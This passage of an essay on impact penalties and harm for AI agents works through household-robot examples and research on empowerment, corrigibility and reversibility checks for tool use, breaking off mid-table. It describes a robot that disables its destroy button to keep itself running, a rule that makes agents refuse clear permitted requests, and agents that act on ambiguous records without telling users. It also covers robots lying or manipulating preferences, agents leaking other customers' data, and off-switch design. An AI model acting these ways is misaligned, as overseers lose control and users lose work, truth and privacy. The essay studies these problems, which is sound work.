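The difference is that half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of treatment 2 is $0.2\times0.5=0.1$, while that of treatment 1 is zero. An agent that maximizes $U-\lambda h$, with any positive weight $\lambda$ on harm, will choose treatment 1. Survival rates alone can't explain this choice, because it depends on what would have happened to each patient without treatment.

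This definition handles the bread example better than relative reachability does. If the householder prefers the bread to the flour, baking it makes her better off than doing nothing would, so the harm is zero even when the cupboard is empty. But the definition doesn't reliably separate wrongs from losses. The table applies it to the legal cases, assuming that Ashby cared only about who won, and compares each result with the final decision.

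| Case | Harm compared with doing nothing | Did the claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing Ashby's vote, if it couldn't change the result | 0 | Yes |
| Opening a rival school in Gloucester | 12 or 28 pence per child each quarter | No |
| Diverting the water that fed Bradford's springs | A smaller water supply | No |

For Ashby, the default is accepting his vote, which is what the constables would ordinarily have done.

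Another of the paper's examples has the same limitation. An AI assistant managing Alice's investment finds a trade that is certain to earn her an extra $10. Measured by her return, the trade benefits her and causes no harm. The calculation would be the same if Alice had told the assistant not to touch her account, even though the trade would then break her instruction.

The definition can include such instructions, because $U$ can depend on the action as well as the outcome. The designers could subtract 1 from the householder's utility whenever the robot reads her diary, and the harm from reading it would then be 1 instead of 0. To do this, they would have to know that she objects and how much.

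The same fix would not work for the Gloucester case, because the masters did earn less after the new school opened. A utility function that showed no loss would misstate how well off they were.

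## The case for counting the options of the people affected

Richens and colleagues' definition of harm measures losses to people, but it needs a utility function showing how well off each person is. Counting what people can still do requires less information. On this view, the AUP and relative reachability penalties are wrong to count the agent's options instead of those of the people it affects, a criticism Heitzig and Potham (2026) make in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

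Suppose the household robot puts all the flour on a shelf that only it can reach. It can take the flour down in a moment, so its own options hardly change and its penalty is close to zero. But the householder can't undo the move herself, so she can't bake anything until the robot takes the flour down.

Counting her options also changes how using up the flour for bread compares with breaking the heirloom vase. The robot can never replace the flour, but she can buy more, so if an order empties the cupboard, she only has to go to the shop. Nobody can replace the vase, so breaking it is now the larger loss. Under relative reachability, using up the flour was the larger loss.

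### Rewarding an agent for what others can do next

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' prospects to the reward. In their basic setup, the agent finishes its task and then others act in the world it has left behind. When the agent reaches a final state $s'$, its reward is

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

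Before that, it receives only the first term, its ordinary task reward $r_1$ weighted by $\alpha_1$. Each $V$ is a possible value function for whoever comes next, and $V(s')$ is how well they can expect to do from $s'$. $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right value function, and $\alpha_2$ sets how much weight the agent gives to their prospects.

The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues uses a similar sum, but its values measure how well the agent itself could do later tasks. Here the values can belong to others, who may have different abilities and may not act optimally.

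Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents each have to make a box. Both need wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, but there is only one key. In one experiment, the agents worked at the same time, the second followed fixed rules, and the first received a share $\alpha_2$ of the second agent's reward on top of its own. Each agent lost 1 point of reward per step.

| Weight $\alpha_2$ on the second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
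|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With the lowest weights, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can never finish. Returning the key leaves the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90, so it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds $1/90$, or about 0.011. With a weight above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first. A penalty on the first agent's own lost options would give it little reason to return the key, since it can still do everything the key allows while holding it.

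Another of their examples is closer to the diary. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest route crosses a garden belonging to agent 2, who loses 20 each time someone walks through it. The acting agent cuts through the garden if it gives agent 2 no weight, and goes around if it gives agent 2 a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 to build a fence so that agent 3 has to go around too, because agent 3's walk through the garden would count as a loss of 200.

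Crossing the garden need not stop its owner from going anywhere or doing anything. The formula protects her because the designers included the 20 points in her reward function, so it depends on knowing what she minds as well as what she can do. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent has a probability distribution over other agents' values or rewards, but leave open how it would get a realistic one. As with the definition of harm, protecting the diary this way would require knowing that the householder objects.

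### Comparing people's prospects with the AI on and off

Turner later described a standard for people's abilities that he calls non-obstruction. It starts with a set $S$ of goals that a person might have. For each goal $P$, it compares how well she would do by that goal with the AI switched on and with it switched off. The AI is non-obstructive if

$$V_P(\text{on}) \ge V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ in } S$$

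Here $V_P$ is what she would actually achieve given her abilities and behavior, which may be less than the best anyone could achieve in her position. The baseline is the world with the AI off. Nobody has to know which goal is hers, as long as it is in $S$.

Turner offers this as a way to think about AI systems, not as a reward for training them. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyze it formally alongside shutdown instructability, a form of following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They prove that shutdown instructability preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

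### Human power as an objective

Heitzig and Potham go further and make human power the robot's whole objective. They define a goal $g$ as a set of states, and $C_g(s)$ as the discounted probability that a person starting from $s$ will attain it, given how she and the robot behave. They describe this as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. Her power is then

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

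They suggest $\zeta = 2$, which makes reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose between two goals and is certain to attain whichever they choose has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. Someone with four goals and only a 50% chance of attaining each has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) includes a small test in which a locked door stood between a simulated human and a goal that a robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

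This objective also handles irreversible orders well. Suppose the householder gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay makes attaining her goal worth 1% less. If the robot obeys immediately, the discounted probability that she gets what she wants is about 0.89. If it asks her once to confirm, the probability rises to 0.964, and if it asks twice, it falls slightly to 0.958. So the robot asks once whether she wants to use all the flour, and bakes the bread if she says yes. It has to obey eventually, because otherwise bread would not be among the goals she can attain.

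Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant using a related objective called empowerment. In its technical sense, empowerment is the amount of information a person's actions carry about what happens next. It is high when different actions lead to different futures. The assistant learned to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer faced a real decision. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The result suggests that leaving decisions to people can make an assistant more useful, but the task gave the assistant no reason to lie or pry.

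### Helping one person at another's expense

Designers who count people's options have to decide whose options to count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in small grids where a bystander was pursuing their own goals. Boxes could block either person's way. The table gives the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

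| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Freezing lasted three steps, after which the bystander could move again. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant trained to infer goals treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. They argue that relative reachability and AUP can miss losses of this kind, because a state may remain reachable even though the bystander's choices no longer have much influence on whether it comes about.

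The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the empowerment of both people. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But it significantly reduced the user's reward, and the method doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

Some of these losses may also be acceptable. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for other people to meet. Whether that wrongs anyone depends on who is entitled to the rooms. The court found that the Gloucester schoolmasters had not been wronged, although they had also lost options.

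Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power with a formula that strongly protects the people who have least. With their inequality parameter set to 1, it is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$. If two people have one bit each, the sum is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. Taking away one person's only choice raises their term to 1, so no amount of extra power for the other person can make up for it. They link this protection to the idea of minimal individual rights.

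With three people, the protection can fail. The sum starts at 1.5 and falls almost to 1 if the robot takes away one person's choice and gives the other two enormous power. A smaller sum means a higher $P$, so the robot would make the trade. In Nozick's terms, the formula treats the person's last choice as a very important goal, but not as a side constraint.

### A lie that leaves both choices open

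The householder is about to go out and can either leave at once or check the oven first. If the oven is off, leaving at once is worth 10 to her. If it is on, leaving at once is worth only 2, because her dinner burns. Checking first is worth 9 in either case.

The oven is on. If the robot says nothing, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is on. If the robot tells her the oven is off, she mostly believes it and puts the chance at 5%.

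| What the robot does | Value she expects from leaving at once | Value she expects from checking | What she does | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 6 | 9 | Checks | 9 |
| Says the oven is off | 9.6 | 9 | Leaves | 2 |

Both choices are still open to her after the lie. If designers calculate her value by assuming that she will make the best choice available, it is 9 with or without the lie, and the loss is zero. The loss of 7 appears only if they use the choice she would make given her beliefs. Writing $U(a)$ for what action $a$ is really worth and $b$ for her beliefs, the two calculations are

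$$V_{\text{best}} = \max_a U(a), \qquad V_{\text{actual}} = U(a_b), \quad a_b = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_b[U(a)]$$

Non-obstruction uses the second calculation because it compares what she would actually achieve. The measure of human power does too, provided the robot's model of her behavior includes her beliefs. This improves on AUP, which gave the lie about the oven a penalty of zero.

But in this calculation, a lie counts against the robot only through the effects of the false belief, and some lies have no effect. She leaves without checking only if she thinks the chance that the oven is on is below 12.5%, so if she already distrusts the robot, its lie does her no harm. If the oven is off and the robot says it is on, she checks and gets 9, as she would have if the robot had said nothing. The householder's rule forbids these lies too.

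A lie can even increase people's options. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them less able to attain their goals. For example, the householder and her neighbor could each clear half of a snowy drive, but neither will start without expecting the other to help. If the robot falsely tells each that the other has promised to help, they clear the drive and both can use their cars, so counting their options favors the lie.

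Heitzig and Potham present this as a hypothesis without a formal analysis. They suggest discouraging such lies with an extra penalty on the difference between what people expect others to do and what the robot's model predicts those others will do. That penalty would apply whether or not the false belief took away anyone's options, so it works more like a rule about honesty than a measure of options.

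Whether a lie is reversible depends on what we include in the state. The robot can correct her belief about the oven by telling the truth, but it can't restore a burnt dinner. Her trust may be hard to restore as well. Suppose that after discovering the lie, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the oven is on even when the robot truthfully says it is off. Leaving without checking then seems worth 8.4 to her, so she checks and gets 9. She could have had 10 by trusting the robot. She has lost the option of relying on its word, which leaves her worse off each time she goes out.

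### Manipulation and changed preferences

A lie changes what people believe about their options, while manipulation can also change how much they want them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no agreed definition of manipulation. They characterize it along four axes:

- incentives, meaning whether the system gets more reward in training by influencing people;
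- intent, meaning whether it acts as though it were planning for that influence;
- covertness, meaning how far people are unaware of the attempt to influence them;
- harm, meaning whether the influence leaves them worse off.

On this view, deception is a special case of manipulation, because manipulation doesn't require a false belief. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can manipulate you by telling you about recent crashes that really happened.

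Suppose the householder much prefers cake to bread, but the robot earns more reward for quick jobs and bread is quicker to make. Over several weeks, the robot makes small remarks that she hardly notices, until she prefers bread. The flour, the oven and the robot's skills are unchanged, so she can still have either.

| | Value of cake | Value of bread |
|---|---|---|
| By her original preferences | 10 | 3 |
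| By her new preferences | 2 | 8 |

She now orders bread. By her original preferences, she gets 3 when she could have had 10, a loss of 7. By her new preferences, she gets 8 when cake would have given her 2, a gain of 6. The list of things she can choose from doesn't show which calculation is right.

Non-obstruction gives an answer by holding the goal fixed. If she originally wanted to eat cake, the robot's remarks led her to do worse by that goal, so the robot obstructed her. Turner gives a similar example of someone who asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up buying blue ones no matter what they originally wanted.

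But people's preferences also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues warn against using someone's initial state as the baseline, because people change even when nobody manipulates them. One alternative is to estimate how their preferences would have changed without the system. That brings back the problem of choosing a baseline, since designers must decide what "without the system" means. This baseline also favors whatever changes would have happened anyway, which could include becoming more polarized.

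Harm is the only one of the four axes that a loss of options could measure directly. The others depend on how and why the system influences people. For example, two conversations could leave the householder with the same options and the same taste for bread, even though she knew that the robot was trying to persuade her, and agreed to listen, in only one of them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines disempowerment without requiring any loss of capacity. By its definition, an AI assistant disempowers someone in a particular situation if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own or her actions less faithful to her values. In one of its examples, someone asks an AI to draft a public comment about clearing a forest, and the draft misrepresents her position. She can still write her own comment, but the one submitted doesn't express what she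 thinks.

Researchers used an automated tool to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because they usually couldn't see what happened afterwards. The most common severe form was severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average.

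That finding is a problem for Turner's hope that people's disapproval would restrain an agent. The householder has no reason to switch the robot off if she likes the way it is changing her mind. Her approval also makes the manipulation hard to reverse. Once she prefers bread, she does not want her old taste back, and a robot that tried to restore it without her agreement would be manipulating her again. Some people do come to regret being manipulated. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and later said "it wasn't me".

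### The diary back in its drawer

When the robot returns the diary, it restores every object in the house, but it still knows what the diary says. If the designers add a list of who has read the diary to the state description, reading it becomes irreversible, because the list can only grow, just as the flour stock can only fall.

The measure of human power then falls. Suppose the two goals are that the diary stays secret and that somebody else knows what it says. Before the robot reads the diary, the householder can achieve either goal, the first by keeping quiet and the second by asking the robot to read it. Ignoring discounting, she has one bit of power. Once the robot has read the diary without asking, she can no longer keep it secret, and her power falls to zero.

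A robot that reads the diary only at her request leaves both goals attainable until she decides. So the measure can distinguish prying from reading with permission, which no count of the robot's own options did. This is the strongest result supporting the view that earlier penalties counted the wrong party's options.

The result depends on a description of the world that includes who knows what, which covers a great many facts. When the robot looks into a cupboard and sees six mugs, the householder loses the ability to keep their number secret. Heitzig and Potham deliberately make their measure neutral between goals, so it depends only on how attainable the goals are. Learning the number of mugs therefore removes one bit, the same as reading the diary. To count reading the diary as a greater loss, designers would need to know that she considers it private.

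A machine might also be able to delete what it has read. Deletion restores the earlier state if the state records who knows the diary's contents now, but nothing can restore it if the state records who has ever read them. A neighbor who heard about the diary from the robot couldn't choose to forget, and the householder would find it hard to check that the robot had deleted everything.

Now suppose the robot reads the diary, tells nobody and never uses what it learned. The householder doesn't find out, so she acts as she would have otherwise, and her plans turn out the same way. Like Ripstein's nap in someone else's bed, secretly reading the diary is wrong even though it takes away none of the victim's options, apart from keeping the diary unread.

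### Teaching, persuasion and help

Penalizing any change in what people believe or want would be a simpler way to catch lies and manipulation, but it can penalize the truth as much as a lie. In the oven example, the robot's lie lowered the householder's estimate of the chance that the oven was on from 50% to 5%. If the robot had truthfully said the oven was on, her estimate might have risen from 50% to 95%. Both statements move her belief by 45 percentage points, so the penalty would be the same.

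Carroll and colleagues describe a system that orders math exercises so that students learn more. The system would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe, and students can consent to that influence. Honest persuasion is similar, because a good argument may change your mind, and you may have been hoping to hear one.

Penalizing any change in people's options would have a related problem, because it would also penalize helpful changes. Suppose the oven is off and the robot truthfully tells her so. She leaves at once and gets 10 instead of the 9 she would have got by checking. Under a penalty like AUP's, the robot would lose 1 for helping her. Such a penalty would also discourage the robot in Heitzig and Potham's test from unlocking the door.

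AUP penalizes increases to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, but that reason doesn't apply in the same way to increases in what people can achieve. Alamdari and colleagues therefore propose a version that counts only losses. It replaces $V(s')$ in their formula with

$$\min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. An agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing by making them better off. In one of their examples, an agent plays with a doll and then has to leave it somewhere for the others. An agent with the original formula puts it closer to most of them. With the version that counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make it harder for one of them to reach.

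This version permits help but gives the robot no reason to offer it. Rewarding the robot for increasing people's options gives it a reason to help, but also a reason to keep itself running. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. In most of the cases they consider, the robot leaves the pause button working unless people depend on the robot too much, but it disables the destroy button because pressing it would permanently end the robot's help. Destroying the robot is also one of the householder's options, and the robot removes it to protect the others.

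## The case for checking rules and reversibility separately

Counting the householder's options instead of the robot's still doesn't protect her diary unless the designers know that she considers it private. Designers can use two separate checks rather than look for one measure that covers everything. They write down the rules they know and check each action against them, then check whether anyone could undo the action. The rules cover lies and prying, which may leave nothing to undo, while the reversibility check covers lasting damage that nobody thought to forbid.

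### Truthfulness above low impact

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds this separation into the reward of a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it and shut it down. He argues that if designers merge every norm into one learned score, nothing guarantees that obedience or low impact will take priority when it conflicts with the task. He therefore gives the reward five separate terms.

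The simplest version is a game with one round. The assistant sees part of the situation and sends the human a message. It can then disable the off-switch and act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or shut the assistant down. The terms, from the highest weight to the lowest, are:

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
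| Access to the off-switch | Minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | Minus an AUP-style penalty |
| Task | Usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The low-impact term is

$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|m_i - m'_i\right|$$

There are $k$ auxiliary rewards, each between 0 and 1. The assistant may not know the exact state, so $m_i$ and $m'_i$ are the values of reward $i$ that it expects before and after it acts. Doing nothing would leave its beliefs unchanged, so $m_i$ is the baseline. The original AUP compares how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary reward in the future, but this version compares only the rewards themselves, before and after one step.

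The household robot's lie about the oven still has a low-impact penalty of zero, but it lowers the truthfulness score from 1 to −1. The assistant maximizes the weighted sum of all five terms, and Nayebi chooses the weights $\alpha_3$ for truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ for low impact and $\alpha_5$ for the task so that

$$\alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

Replacing a lie with a true message, or with silence, gains $2\alpha_3$. At worst, the impact penalty rises from 0 to 1, which loses $\alpha_4$, and the task score falls from $B$ to $-B$, which loses $2B\alpha_5$. The condition makes the gain larger than both losses together, so a lie always scores lower than the truth or silence. For example, with $B=1$, $\alpha_3=6$, $\alpha_4=5$ and $\alpha_5=1$, replacing the lie gains 12 and loses at most 7.

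Nayebi's ranking matters when the truth has a larger impact than the lie. AUP could penalize the robot more for admitting it had been in the householder's bedroom than for denying it. Under Nayebi's ranking, the denial always scores worse than some honest alternative.

That alternative may be to say nothing, since an assistant that sends no message gets the full truthfulness score. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can leave out crucial information, and relies on the low-impact term to prevent irreversible acts the human hasn't approved. The assistant chooses among the permitted true messages by predicting how the human will respond and which response is best for the task. If the designers got the task reward wrong, the assistant may pick the facts most likely to win approval for the wrong action.

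An honest mistake counts as a lie here because a message must match the actual state, which the assistant may not fully see. The robot can avoid this by reporting what its sensor shows instead of what the oven is doing, since Nayebi's language includes statements about the assistant's own observations.

In practice, an agent would have to learn these scores, and it might not choose the best action. For the one-round game, Nayebi proves that

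$$\Pr(\text{lie}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5}$$

where $\varepsilon$ combines the errors in the learned scores with the errors in planning. With the weights above, the denominator is 5, so an error of 0.1 limits the chance of a lie to 2%.

The guarantee is harder to extend to many steps, because avoiding a lie now could lead to worse scores later. Nayebi's proof requires the denominator to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest total score possible in one step. With AUP's default of $\gamma=0.996$, the denominator would have to exceed $498B_{\max}$, but it is always below $2B_{\max}$. Nayebi notes that larger weights can't fix this when $\gamma$ is 0.5 or more, and suggests limiting the size of the rewards instead. So the proof doesn't directly cover an agent that plans as far ahead as the AUP agents did.

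None of the five terms mentions privacy. The robot still can't secretly read the diary, because the deference term makes it propose the action and wait for an answer. But it also has to ask before dusting a shelf, so the householder would spend her day approving chores.

### Five classes of tool use

A reversibility check could reduce these interruptions by letting the agent go ahead with anything it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for this purpose and apply them to 536 software tools that AI agents can use for tasks such as editing files or querying databases. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to other software.

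| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
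| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or make good | Never act without authorization | 115 |

Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message, because people may already have read it. If an action merely triggers a notification, the class depends on how easily the agent can reverse the action itself.

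This scheme avoids the problem of counting flour levels. If the robot can order more flour at a known price, using it up is R2, however precisely the designers measure the stock. If only the householder can replace it, using it up is R3. The robot would normally have to ask her in either case, but she has already ordered the bread. Her order settles whether the robot may bake, not whether it can get the flour back. Waghmare and Sufi explicitly decline to use reversibility as a substitute for authorization or for judging how serious an action is.

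They also found that restoring an earlier state can cause new damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and somebody else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four variants of the test. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. If the result had been compared only with the starting state, restoring the copy would have looked like a perfect undo.

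### Private records in the lowest class

Reading a file usually changes nothing outside the agent, so by Waghmare and Sufi's definition it belongs in R0, whether the file is a recipe, a colleague's medical records or the householder's diary. The suggested policy for R0 is to act without asking, so an agent could read private records and pass the reversibility check every time.

In their system, an R0 label leaves existing permissions in force, so a separate rule can still block the reading. Without such a rule, the classification won't stop it. Since 62% of the tools are in R0, most tools depend on access rules alone to block forbidden actions.

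The system also protects some private information after an agent has read it. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the system treats every tool that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. This would make the robot ask before sending the diary to a neighbor, but not before reading it.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, show how reading can lead to a leak during ordinary work. They used a simulated shop where AI agents handle customers' requests, and gave some customers a namesake with the same zip code. When a search returned both accounts, the agents usually read both profiles to work out which was right. In about 30% of conversations with a customer who knew their own street address, the agents revealed details from the other person's account.

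Those leaks appeared in the agents' chat messages, so a check of tool use alone would probably have missed them. A better search tool returned no account until the customer gave a matching street. With this tool, agents leaked nothing from the other account and completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The tool's designers had to decide in advance who was entitled to see an account, and they could not have learned that from a reversibility label.

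### Approvals for ordinary work

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often their check would interrupt an agent by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In the 1,209 runs where nobody had planted malicious instructions, the check would have paused the agent 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is roughly 22% of the agent's tool calls.

The table compares it with two simpler policies. For 29 of the successful attacks in the other runs, the researchers could identify the action that carried out the attack, and they counted how many of those actions each policy would have paused.

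| Policy | Pauses in benign runs | Attack actions paused | Successful benign runs without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 | 312 of 770 |
| Ask before anything that writes data | 1,895 | 18 of 29 | 118 of 770 |
| Five classes with session tracking | 1,904 | 29 of 29 | 119 of 770 |

So only 15% of the successful benign runs would have finished without a pause. Sorting actions into five classes also led to no fewer interruptions than asking before every write. It caught 11 more attacks, but only because it treated retrieving a web page as a possible way to leak data.

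These figures may overstate or understate the burden in real use. The replay kept counting after each pause, although a refusal could have changed the rest of the run. It also had no pre-approved budget for R2 actions, though one might have removed some pauses. The researchers tested saving a copy of a file before changing it so that the agent could restore it, but this removed only one pause from the benign runs.

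The labels on the 536 tools are a weaker part of the evidence. The researchers drafted and checked them with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the original labels for 75 tools, put 67 in a higher class, and put 6 in a lower one. If his ratings are closer to the truth, agents following the draft labels would do too much without asking.

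Some of the disagreement behind the 51% match came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, so Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the figure as a measure of accuracy. But an agent needs to answer those questions before it acts. If a check rates the same action R1 one day and R3 the next, the agent can't rely on it to decide whether to ask.

### When agents can undo a mistake

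The suggested policy for R1 is to act and then tell the user, because a cancelled booking is easy to restore only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Zhao and colleagues hold that an agent may act on an assumption only if it has seen that the assumption is true, the user has confirmed it, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

In one of the tests, the user wants Sophia Silva's flight cancelled. The agent's search returns one reservation, along with a match count of two. The agent could look at the other reservation or ask which one the user means.

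The researchers also tested 13 agents in a version where they stated in the tool's description that the user could undo the action, and provided a tool for restoring the record. Agents that had held back when the action was permanent acted more often in this version. In the test where the search counted two matches, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs where they acted. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the undo tool led to more action without the disclosure that would have justified it.

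In two related tests, some agents acted much more often when they could undo the action. The increase was 21 to 44 percentage points for four agents when the request named a different record before the ambiguous one. It was 29 to 38 points for three agents when the search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match.

The researchers also tested a written rule in cases where nobody could undo the action. They told agents to act only within what the user's words authorized, and to ask if a description matched more than one record. With this rule, the 36 earlier agents in the study acted despite a count of two matching records in 9% of runs, down from 54% without it.

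But with the rule, 16 of those agents acted in no more than a quarter of runs even when the request was clear and exactly one record matched. Only seven agents kept acting on clear requests while mostly stopping on unclear ones. Adding a rule to an agent's instructions can therefore prevent permitted work, much as an impact penalty can stop the robot from baking.

The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, did better. They always looked at the second reservation when the search reported one, and then never cancelled either reservation without asking, even without the extra rule. The researchers did not test these models on the version with an undo tool, so the poor disclosure rates apply only to earlier agents.

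### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's published rules for its models, called the Model Spec, also separate honesty, privacy and side effects. The company revised them on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version starts from five values, including honesty and minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and does, and minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions. A lie about the oven would therefore break the honesty rule even if it had no consequences.

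The Model Spec also ranks its rules. Root-level rules can come only from the document itself, while users can explicitly override user-level rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found that OpenAI had moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. The description of the purpose of root-level rules now also puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information.

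This resembles Nayebi's design, in which an impact penalty ranks below a rule about what the agent may say. It also suits the bread order, because the householder should be able to tell the robot to use all her flour. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he mentions that Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference, given what users could already authorize.

The wording he quotes is about exposing private information, so it might not protect the householder from a robot that reads the diary and tells nobody.

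Another root-level rule requires the model to treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. This addresses a mistake like the one in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, where Claude models had been told they were in a simulation but reached real systems. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all of an action's effects, since it makes little sense to treat only side effects as real.

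KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the new version of the Model Spec, models should also make their errors and risks visible and not evade correction or shutdown. AUP can penalize a robot for reporting its own mistakes, so a rule requiring such reports would have to outrank the impact penalty to have any effect. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants from its models, and the company says the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

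Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the focus on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. A model with good character might leave a diary alone even if no rule mentioned diaries, which would help with unwritten prohibitions. But character is harder to turn into a separate check, because a program can test whether an action is on a list of forbidden ones much more easily than whether a considerate person would do it.

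### Acts that no rule mentions

Even with two checks, designers still have to write a list of rules, and an incomplete list was the original problem. Nayebi's terms cover lies but not privacy, and Waghmare and Sufi leave authorization to whoever sets up the agent. If the householder forgets to mention her diary, a rule check won't protect it.

The reversibility check can make up for some of these omissions, because it doesn't depend on a list of what is forbidden. Suppose the robot needs shelf space for flour and finds a box of old letters. It has no instructions about letters, but throwing them away is irreversible, so it asks, and the householder tells it to keep them. This adds a rule to the list before any harm is done. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, an explainer from before the October revision, gives side effects a similar role. It calls for agents to fill in the details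 of incomplete instructions while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

| Act | What the rules say | Can it be undone? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the diary | Forbidden | There is nothing to undo | The rule stops it |
| Baking the ordered bread | Authorized | Only by getting more flour | The robot bakes |
| Throwing out the letters | Nothing | No | The robot asks |
| Reading the letters | Nothing | There is nothing to undo | The robot reads them |

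The last row is the remaining gap, and designers can shrink it by choosing which rules to write. Suppose there are 100 ways to wrong the householder, half of them cause lasting damage that the reversibility check would catch, and the designers have time to write rules against 50. If they choose those 50 without considering reversibility, about 25 of the wrongs that leave no lasting damage will get past both checks. If they write all 50 rules against breaking fragile objects and other lasting damage, all 50 wrongs that leave no lasting damage will get past. If they first write rules against the wrongs that leave no lasting damage, such as lying and prying, the two checks together cover all 100, provided that the labels are right and the householder reads each request before she approves it.

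## Can the penalty match the prohibitions without being told them?

Researchers disagree most about whether an impact penalty can do without the list of rules that the two separate checks need.

### One kilogram of poison or ten of oxygen

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to the plant's output. It can choose among several reactions that leave different waste. To protect the surroundings, the designers subtract a penalty for the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline in which the plant is idle.

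Suppose two reactions make the same amount of product, worth a reward of 10.

| Choice | Waste | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
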